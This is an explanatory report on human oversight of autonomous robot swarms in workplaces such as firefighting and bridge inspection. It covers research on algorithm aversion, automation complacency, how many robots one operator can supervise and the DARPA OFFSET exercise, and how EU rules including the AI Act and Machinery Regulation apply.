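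People don't reject algorithms from the start, however. As Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) explain in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, most participants in the earlier experiments chose the algorithm when they had no information about its performance. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. In their own experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

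Professionals who regularly made forecasts were less willing to take the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. The 2016 paper cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% of whom used algorithms for clinical predictions. So experiments with the public may underestimate how strongly the people who do the job will resist a robot.

More reliable robots would make fewer mistakes for people to judge, but this may only postpone the problem. If a swarm fails on 1% of jobs and a crew attends 100 jobs a year, the crew has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure within a year. If it fails on 0.1% of jobs, the crew reaches the same chance after ten years. By then the crew may also expect perfection, and so be more shocked by a failure. Telling crews the failure rate before they start would probably help more than another small improvement in reliability.

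### Control for its own sake

In one of the 2016 experiments, 288 people predicted how well 20 real high school students had done in a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They had a statistical model to help them and knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change ten of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group saw the predictions and could use them however they liked.

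People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and they made better predictions as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could modify it made little difference to their choice. If they had wanted control mainly to correct the model's errors, they should have strongly preferred having more of it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't particularly care about having more.

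In a further study, people also preferred to use another participant's predictions if they could modify them, so the desire to modify predictions isn't specific to those made by machines. A firefighter who wants to adjust a robot's plan might want to adjust a colleague's plan too.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and the model was off by about 80. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose it.

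Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't see the charts, which isn't a significant difference. The charts may have had a small effect that the study couldn't detect, since the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably find an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Still, the result gives little support to employers who hope that explanations will make up for a lack of control.

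The errors show what control cost and what it gained:

| What people could do | Average error |
|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged or not at all | 128 bikes |
| Adjust it by up to 50 bikes or not use it | 110 bikes |
| Change it freely | 100 bikes |

All three groups did worse than the model would have done alone. If people who accepted the unchanged model were off by its usual 80 bikes, those who rejected it must have been off by about 180 to produce an average of 128. If people who rejected the adjustable model did equally badly, those who adjusted it were off by only about 85. Adjusting the model therefore did little harm compared with rejecting it.

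The predictions were about bikes and exam results, with a few pounds at stake, so the percentages won't apply to a fire. The finding could still help employers. A crew might accept a swarm's search plan more readily if the officer could change the order of a few rooms, which would make the plan only slightly worse.

Giving people control could also be misused. In another of the 2016 experiments, people who could modify the algorithm were more likely to believe that it was better than they were. An employer could give staff a control that hardly does anything, and they might think more highly of a bad robot as a result. They would accept the robot more readily, but their trust would be less well calibrated. One test is whether the control lets the person prevent the errors she is worried about. Letting an officer change the order of rooms, for example, fails this test if she fears that the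 robot will open a window.

### Skill and standing

Professionals also consider their own position. The bridge inspector's worry about losing hands-on skills is partly practical, because someone must be able to tell when the robots are wrong. A company could address this worry by having people inspect some bridges by hand, even when robots would do it more cheaply.

Concern for reputation is another reason. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers combine an algorithm's forecast with their own information. Whether they follow or override the forecast reveals something about how skilled they are. Low-skill workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputation, even if they understand it and don't dislike it.

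Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. A skilled officer spots and overrides those five. A less skilled officer can't tell which are wrong, but knows that someone who never overrides the swarm looks replaceable, so she overrides five at random. On average, she corrects 0.25 errors and spoils 4.75 good recommendations, leaving 9.5 errors instead of the original five. If her chief sees only the number of overrides, the two officers look equally skilled.

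Weitzner's paper is theoretical, so it shows that concern for reputation could lead people to reject good advice, but not how often this happens. Fire crews might not behave this way, particularly if they review each job together and discuss who was right. The fear of looking replaceable would probably grow as the swarm improved, because a skilled officer would have fewer chances to show that she adds anything.

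How an employer presents the robots may matter. Takayama and colleagues labelled the middle of their scale "both robots and people" for half of their respondents and "either" for the other half. The first group was more favourable towards robots. The researchers conclude that people prefer robots to work with humans rather than replace them, although the change in wording could also have affected how people used the middle of the scale. Robohub's *The future of rescue robotics* reports that rescue workers also see robots as tools to support them, not as autonomous replacements.

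### Which reasons weaken as robots improve

| Reason for a human decision | Effect of better robots | What else could address it |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows more | Weakens, except for knowledge that nobody gives the robot | Better sensors, shared records, a person who resolves conflicting reports |
| Unspecified side effects | Weakens slowly and is hard to test | Human approval for actions that nobody can undo |
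| Someone must answer | Remains | A named person who sets limits and has the power to enforce them |
| Harsher judgement of machines | Failures become rarer but perhaps more shocking | Honest failure rates before first use |
| Control for its own sake | Remains | Small but real adjustments |
| Skill and standing | May grow stronger | Regular practice, reviews that reward good judgement |

The first two reasons probably explain much of what professionals say, since most of the objections in the 2020 study were about what robots can't do. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also cites research by Castelo and colleagues (2019) in which people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how well they thought it worked than on how uneasy it made them. Resistance should therefore fall as robots improve, especially for jobs like sorting coats, where a mistake does little harm and nobody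 needs to answer for it.

Firefighters will probably continue to want a person to make the decisions. Even if a robot swarm performed excellently, a fire service would still need someone to answer for a death, and officers would still want some say in what happens. Neither requires a person to approve every action, though. A commander who sets limits before the robots go in can answer for them, and an officer who can redirect a few robots has some control. Catching the robots' mistakes is more demanding, because the person needs to see what the robots are about to do, have information they lack, and have time to stop them.

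## Does a human in the loop do what people expect of it?

People who want a human in the loop mostly expect that person to catch the robots' mistakes and be accountable for the result. The person's ability to do either depends on what they know and what they can change at the time. Someone who approves sixty robot decisions an hour is in the loop but may not prevent any mistakes.

### What the person needs

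Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, or at least its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including what each possible action would lead to. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which requires staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk in the first place. For an officer who supervises fifty robots in a burning building, they might look like this:

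| Condition | She has it if | She lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The robots obey a stop command within seconds | The robots have lost radio contact |
| Epistemic access | Her tablet shows which rooms are doubtful | Her tablet shows only "third floor clear" |
| Self-control | She watches for short spells and has no other job | She has stared at an uneventful screen for three hours |
| Fitting intentions | Her chief wants a safe search | Her chief wants a fast search and counts every halt against her |

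Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if people dislike pressing it. But an employer can discourage people from using a real option, for example by requiring a written report every time they overrule the robots.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A person therefore needs much the same things to catch mistakes as to be responsible for them. Someone who couldn't have known about a danger or done anything about it isn't responsible for the accident, though she may still be blamed for it and so end up in the moral crumple zone.

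Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much of each is enough, because that depends on the job. The list is therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with an oversight arrangement than for certifying that it is good.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen listed six actions and people had up to seven seconds to choose. One group could choose any of the six. For the others, software greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the software always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

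People with a single available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups, and felt less responsible for the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

The better results with a single action give little support for human oversight, because the software had already picked the right action and could have carried it out itself. The person could only refuse it, and people deliberately refused every action in under 2% of decisions across the whole experiment. Faas and colleagues ask whether to require human oversight in a design like this, which weakens the overseer's sense of responsibility and doesn't benefit from her involvement.

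People who had two actions to choose from felt as responsible as those who had six, so offering two seems like a good compromise. But a designer could pair a sensible action with an absurd one, and the person might feel responsible for a choice the software had made. Faas and colleagues also warn about this. Their participants were also lay people, and no real drone crashed.

### Meaningful human control

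Philosophers have developed a broader idea, "meaningful human control", from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition is that people can trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

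The robots that blocked the east exit failed the tracking condition. The fire service sent them in to find people without hindering the crew, but they responded only to heat and to their distance from one another. Robots can track people's reasons quite well without a human in the loop. For example, a rule to clear doorways when firefighters approach would have made these robots track the crew's reasons better, even with nobody watching. An officer with a stop button would not have achieved this if she couldn't see the doorway, so a system can have a human in the loop without being under meaningful human control.

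Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent. An engineer at the manufacturer may understand the robots' rules but consider fires the fire service's responsibility, while the officer accepts responsibility for the fire but does not know how the rules work. Each meets only half of the tracing condition. The fire service could teach the officer the rules or give the engineer a formal role in deciding where the swarm may go.

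Both conditions are hard to check. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, a crew may want doors forced open when the building's owner does not. Longo adds that people should be able to contest what the system does, as well as understand it and answer for it. He also warns that organisations tend to turn such principles into logs, prompts and sign-offs, which may show control on paper while the operator loses any practical chance to interrupt. An approval button is probably the simplest example of such a measure.

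### Watching machines that seldom fail

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, including watching for failures. She added that people find it very difficult to keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and that they lose skills they don't use. When the automation fails, the situation is probably unusual, so operators need more skill than they did before the job was automated, even though their skills have declined.

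Suppose a robot swarm makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 proposals, and an officer approves 60 proposals in a shift. She will encounter a serious mistake about once every 17 shifts. In the other shifts, she gets the same result whether she studies each proposal or taps "approve" without looking, and because tapping is quicker, it becomes a habit.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They distinguished complacency from automation bias, in which people rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. As a result, people miss problems that the machine doesn't report and follow wrong advice. An officer might fail to search room 14 because the map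 shows it as clear, or send a crew to an empty floor because the swarm recommended it.

Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a machine works well. A manager who only tells staff to stay alert is therefore asking them to do something that seems pointless almost every day.

A person who has stopped following the work also takes over late. Hussein and Abbass describe how people with too little to do become observers and get much worse at correcting failures. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who takes over from a drone swarm may have only seconds. If she needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening, a drone flying at five metres a second travels 100 metres before she acts. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, the video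 stopped while people chose, but a real drone with a broken camera would keep flying while they decided.

How badly people cope with a failure depends on what the machine had been doing for them. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at dealing with failures. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. A map of heat readings and doubtful rooms may therefore leave an officer better prepared for a failure than the instruction "send the crew to floor three". But the map also gives her more work on every ordinary job, so a service would have to weigh that against how often the swarm fails and how much harm a failure does.

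### Do the two together decide better?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This contradicts the common assumption that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. Combining them tended to help where people had been better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI had been better.

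For example, suppose the swarm picks the right floor 90% of the time. An officer corrects half of its wrong choices, but also replaces a tenth of its right ones with wrong ones. Together they are right 81% + 5% = 86% of the time, so her supervision makes the result worse. To improve on the swarm while still correcting half of its wrong choices, she would have to change fewer than one in 18 of its right ones.

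Most of the experiments tested advice from a computer, not robots in an emergency. Their averages also count all errors equally, while a fire service may want a person there to catch the one error that would kill somebody. Even so, adding a person does not necessarily make a good robot safer.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can therefore make faulty systems look legitimate. Green wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed, because some operators have identified errors by automated systems.

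Both views support testing human oversight in practice. A fire service could put ten wrong reports into a drill and count how many its officers catch. If they catch two, the service shouldn't treat the officers as a safeguard, even if its procedures do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so some employers may need this kind of evidence anyway.

### How many robots can one person handle?

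An overseer also has to divide their attention among all the robots. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues worked out a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, a number they called the fan-out.

Suppose a person spends some time instructing a robot (the interaction time), and it then works acceptably by itself for a while (the neglect time). While it works, she can attend to others. The number she can fit in is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the first robot gives

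fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and then works alone for 120 seconds, one person can handle 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 robots. For that person to handle 100, each robot would have to work alone for 99 × 20 = 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes. If each robot still worked alone for only 120 seconds, the person would have about 1.2 seconds to attend to each one.

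These figures are optimistic. They assume that the robots need help one after another in a neat sequence, and that the person switches between them instantly. If she needs ten seconds to remember what each robot was doing, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to five. If the robots need help at random moments, some have to queue. With seven robots and the original average times, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 32 seconds, with one or two robots usually standing idle. (The model assumes that both times vary according to an exponential distribution.)

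Neglect time also varies with the robot's surroundings. A robot may work unattended for half an hour in an empty corridor but for only ten seconds in one full of people. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that there is no universal limit on how many robots a person can supervise, because the number varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

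They also studied what happens when the number of drones changes. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, one of which vanished, and had to report its colour. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to find the task at least as hard as if the number had been low all along. After a small rise, they tended to find it at least as easy as if the number had been high all along. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, but people made more mistakes after an increase.

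The small-step effects were modest, and watching a clip is much simpler than running a mission. Still, an officer whose robots drop out one by one may not feel the relief expected from having fewer robots to supervise. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could use a large change to "shock" an operator out of this leftover strain. That seems risky in an emergency, particularly since sudden increases led to mistakes.

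### Commanding the whole group, and leaving it alone

One person can supervise more robots by giving commands to groups. A command such as "Search the east side first" takes 20 seconds whether it goes to fifty robots or five hundred. If an officer divides 100 robots into five groups, each group works alone for only 4 × 20 = 80 seconds while the officer attends to the other four. But a group command won't free a single robot stuck under a desk.

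*Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (2024) compared ways of organising a robot swarm for environmental monitoring. Swarms with some central structure sent the operator fewer messages than a fully decentralised one and performed better. However, a swarm that centralised too quickly could get stuck on a poor solution, and the robots had to exchange more information among themselves.

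A swarm needs time to settle after each group command, so it can be better to wait a while before giving it another. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) calls this neglect benevolence.

Suppose an officer tells fifty robots to turn left. The robots that receive the command directly turn first, and the rest follow their neighbours. After five seconds, half the group has turned and the formation looks ragged, so the officer thinks the command has failed and sends another. Some robots start from the new heading and others from the old one, and the group may split. If she had waited twenty seconds, all fifty would have turned, and they could have followed her next command together.

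Controlling a swarm too much can make it perform worse. According to Roundtree and colleagues, earlier experiments found that operators had to influence a swarm in places with many obstacles and narrow passages, but that performance fell if they intervened so much that the automation had no chance to work. *Harnessing swarms for directed migration of interacting active particles* (2025) reports a similar effect in a mathematical model of self-propelled particles, where overly frequent commands broke up a band of particles that was already moving the right way. A computer gave those commands, so the problem isn't only human impatience.

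This conflicts with the expectation that a human on the loop will step in as soon as something looks wrong. In a swarm, what looks wrong may be the middle of a normal turn. Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues found in 2015 that people can learn roughly when to intervene, and that they do better if the display shows how far the robots agree. For the fire crew, the tablet might show "38 of 50 robots have turned" and suggest waiting. An emergency stop can't wait, but it also needs careful design, since robots that halt wherever they are may block a doorway.

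### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-known test of large groups of robots was part of OFFSET, a military programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders at the programme's final exercise in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for people, hazards and clues.

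The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a model of the town and gave orders such as "survey this building". Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play. A central dispatcher could choose suitable vehicles nearby, which then planned their own routes. This central control made the vehicles more like a centrally controlled fleet than a robot swarm in the strict sense.

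An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload every five seconds from sensor recordings of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes.

That answer needs some qualification, since both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety in the field and told the commander what to do next. On the main measurement days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and the totals above 100 under a single commander included simulated ones. The researchers also couldn't measure visual workload, because an eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. This could hide a good deal of strain, because the commander's job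 is largely visual.

It is more informative to see when the overload happened. These four periods come from two shifts under the same commander:

| Period | Vehicles | Estimated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Important visitors watching, everything launched at once | 74 real vehicles deployed | Overload in 16% of estimates |
| Rest of that shift | 103 different vehicles deployed, some simulated | Overload in 5% of estimates |
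| Next day, during communication failures | 30 simulated vehicles | Over four minutes of unbroken overload |
| Later in that shift, after a restart | More than 100 simulated vehicles | Mostly normal |

The longest overload of the exercise came with only 30 vehicles, all simulated, so the number of vehicles is a poor guide to the commander's workload. The figure for the visitors' day may be too high, because stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The work grew when the automation failed. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles and had to select each one. The dispatcher didn't distinguish real drones from simulated ones, and launching the wrong one could have endangered staff in the launch area. The commander described "flying blind" at another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

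On the windy second day, some older drones began to fall out of the sky just after launch, while the display wasn't receiving any positions. The commander couldn't send orders until the data came back a few minutes later, and then tried to recall the drones. The commander was in charge throughout, but for those minutes could neither know nor influence what the drones were doing.

Bainbridge's irony therefore applies especially to large groups of vehicles. One person can supervise 100 vehicles because the automation does nearly everything, so when it stops, she has to manage all 100 without its help.

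*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a similar experience in another DARPA competition, in which a team explored underground spaces with robots. The team designed its robots to need hardly any human input, but discovered in the field that a supervisor's quick intervention sometimes helped. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but fairly small improvements to the controls reduced it drastically. This suggests that employers should test the interface with real users before concluding that they need more staff or fewer robots.

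### Ten thousand pictures of a bridge

A bridge inspector has more time than a fire officer but may still have too much to check. Suppose a swarm takes 10,000 pictures of a bridge, 20 of which show a defect. The software flags 95% of the pictures that show a defect and 2% of those that don't.

It will flag 19 of the 20 defects and 2% of the other 9,980 pictures, which is about 200. The inspector therefore receives about 219 flags, and fewer than one in 11 is a real defect. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 18 hours. Even a 2% false-alarm rate, which sounds excellent, creates the burden that the inspectors in the 2020 study feared.

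The software may still be worth having. If the inspector looked at all 10,000 pictures for 20 seconds each, it would take nearly 56 hours, and she would probably miss some defects herself. She can also ask for a different setting. The second and third rows use invented but plausible rates:

| Setting | Flags | Real defects flagged | Defects missed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 219 | 19 | 1 | 18 hours |
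| 90% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 68 | 18 | 2 | 6 hours |
| 100% detection, 5% false alarms | 519 | 20 | 0 | 43 hours |

The last setting appears safest, but that depends on the inspector staying as careful on the 500th flag as on the first. An inspector who dismissed every flag in the first row without looking would be right 91% of the time but would miss every defect on the bridge. If tiredness makes her overlook a fifth of the real defects among the flags, she and the software together find about 15 of the 20, so the software's 95% is a poor measure of the inspection as a whole.

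### Comparing the remedies

These failures have different causes, so no single remedy fixes them all.

| Remedy | Mainly helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for consequential actions | Approval by habit | Small actions can add up to a large harm |
| Alarms ranked by risk | Too many false alarms | Nobody checks the bottom of the list |
| Practice with failures | Loss of skill, missed errors | Takes staff time, and routine practice isn't enough |
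| Adjustable autonomy | Too much or too little work | Somebody has to decide when to change it |
| Limits on fleet size | Overload when automation fails | A fixed number ignores the task |

Restricting approval to consequential actions is probably the best place to start, because it takes little time and saves attention for the decisions that matter. If only three of a swarm's 60 proposals an hour are hard to undo, two-minute approvals take the officer six minutes. But approvals wouldn't have prevented the blocked exit, where three robots each did something that looked harmless. The service also needs a rule or an alarm for the robots' combined effect.

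A system can also refer decisions to a person only when it is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example 95%. The software acts if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This made the joint decisions more accurate for some tasks. The probability holds only if new cases resemble those used to set up the method, so a swarm set up in clean air might act on a wrong answer in smoke without referring it to a person.

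When there are more flags than an inspector has time to check, she should rank them by the chance that the defect is real multiplied by the harm it would do. A surface crack that is 40% likely to be real and would cost £2,000 has an expected cost of £800. A failed weld that is 5% likely to be real and would cost £500,000 has an expected cost of £25,000, so she should check the weld first. She should also always check a few random flags from the bottom of the list, because otherwise she won't find out if the ranking is wrong.

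Practice works best if it includes the machine's failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't prevent complacency, but Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. A bridge company could mix 20 pictures of known defects into the flagged images its inspector reviews. If she finds 16 of them, she is probably catching roughly 80% of the real defects too. The added pictures also give her a reason to keep looking.

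Effective oversight also depends on the rest of the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to ordinary questions of work design, such as whether the task is stimulating, whether overseers can master it and whether they find their contribution meaningful. A fire service could rotate officers between watching the swarm and leading crews, which would relieve boredom and keep up their skills.

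With adjustable autonomy, robots do more when the person is overloaded and less when she has time. Hussein and Abbass associate a fixed level of autonomy with complacency and, in the long run, loss of skill. They consider letting the person, the software or a mixture of the two adjust the level. Adjusting it herself gives the person one more thing to think about when she is busiest, while software that adjusts it can take control away from her without her agreement. They prefer the mixture, in which the software takes over the adjustment only in special circumstances, such as when time is very short.

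Adams and colleagues report that performance improved when an earlier version of the workload algorithm used at OFFSET adjusted a system in a laboratory simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. In the field, however, stress seems to have made the algorithm overestimate physical workload. If the algorithm had controlled the vehicles' autonomy, it might have taken decisions away from a commander who was nervous but coping well.

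A limit on fleet size is the simplest remedy to enforce. As *GURU* (2026) explains, civil rules for small drones allow one person to fly only one aircraft at a time unless they have a waiver. A one-aircraft limit is safe but rules out swarms. A limit of 50 or 100 would be arbitrary, since OFFSET's commander coped with more than 100 simulated vehicles in some cases and was overloaded by 30 in others.

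A better limit on the number of drones per operator would depend on what happens when the automation fails. If an operator has to recall drones one at a time and each takes 20 seconds, recalling 100 takes about 33 minutes. OFFSET's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. With ten minutes of battery left, the operator could recall 30. Flying more than that would require a single command that recalls them all, and drones that land safely by themselves if the command never arrives.

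## What does the law require of autonomous robots at work?

In the EU, most of what employers must do about robots at work comes from older health and safety law, but several other laws also apply. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, concerns whether a machine is safe when a company sells it or first uses it. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. EU law sets no maximum number of ground robots per supervisor, although civil aviation rules can limit a pilot to one small drone.

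The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, for products first marketed or used from then on | 9 December 2026 |
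| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Fifty robots that follow such rules to keep their distance from one another and stop at 70°C may therefore not be an AI system, even if their group behaviour is hard to predict. A trained model that recognises casualties in the robots' camera images would be an AI system.

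An AI system in a robot can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies when the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories of machinery, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

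The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a robot faster or more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. A camera system that brakes for pedestrians is a safety component. A route planner probably isn't if a separate laser scanner would stop the robot in time on any route. The casualty recogniser is harder to classify because it protects people from the fire rather than from the robot.

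A system can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's list of high-risk uses includes workforce management. This covers software that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour or traits. Fleet software that sends the nearest robot to a shelf would not be covered, but it might be if it also gave faster pickers more orders.

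The AI Act has also banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. A robot that told a worker it could see she was frustrated, as the one in Heron and Lau's experiment might have done, could be illegal in a factory if it inferred this from her face or voice.

### How the Omnibus treats machinery

Before the Omnibus, a high-risk braking system in a warehouse robot would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers complained was duplication. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes how the treatment of industrial AI nearly derailed the negotiations. Parliament sought to exempt a range of regulated products, but the final text did this only for machinery.

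Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the Act's articles on logging, information, human oversight and employers no longer apply directly to that AI. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The article slightly overstates its case when it argues that the Machinery Regulation currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the Regulation already has some rules for self-evolving machines, including one on records. But the Regulation has nothing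 comparable to the AI Act's rules on training data, and it doesn't give safety representatives a right to see the records.

The delay is also shorter than it looks, since the AI Act's rules for machinery would not have started until August 2027 anyway. The loss of the employer's duties may last longer. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, including the requirements on logging, information and human oversight, but the list leaves out Article 26, which contains the employer's duties. That article would not fit easily into the Machinery Regulation, which regulates how manufacturers design and build machines.

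### Logging, information and oversight under the AI Act

For software that manages workers, the AI Act's duties still apply directly, and the Omnibus did not amend these four articles:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Make the output interpretable, and supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks |
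| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Employer (as "deployer") | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and inform workers |

Article 12 is less demanding than the fire crews' request for timestamped data. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring, but they don't have to allow a full reconstruction of every decision. Employers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

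Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it. Article 26 is more practical, requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who penalises staff for every override would struggle to show that those staff have the necessary authority.

Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not require employers to consult them or get their consent.

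Many systems will not have to meet these duties for years. If a provider sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the duties until the design changes significantly. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, calls this provision "a loophole", and critics expect it to encourage companies to rush risky systems onto the market. Systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include a fire service, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

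### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation exempts robots designed for the police or the military, but not those designed for fire services. Drones fall mostly under aviation law.

Several machines count as a single machine if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" for a common purpose. The manufacturer must then assess the risks that arise from their interaction. A warehouse fleet controlled by one computer fits this description well. A robot swarm fits less clearly because nothing controls the whole group, although its designers arranged the rules so that the robots would work together.

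If the fifty robots count as one machine, someone had a legal duty to consider whether they might block a doorway. If they count as fifty machines, each could pass its own assessment even if the group could block the doorway. The first reading seems more sensible, but the wording of the law allows either.

A company may have to do this assessment even if it didn't build the robots. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, warns that a user who adds a machine to an existing system may legally become the manufacturer of the whole system if the addition creates new or greater hazards. A fire service that combines robots from two suppliers could be in this position.

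#### The supervisory function

Autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function where relevant. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. It must also travel safely in a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection.

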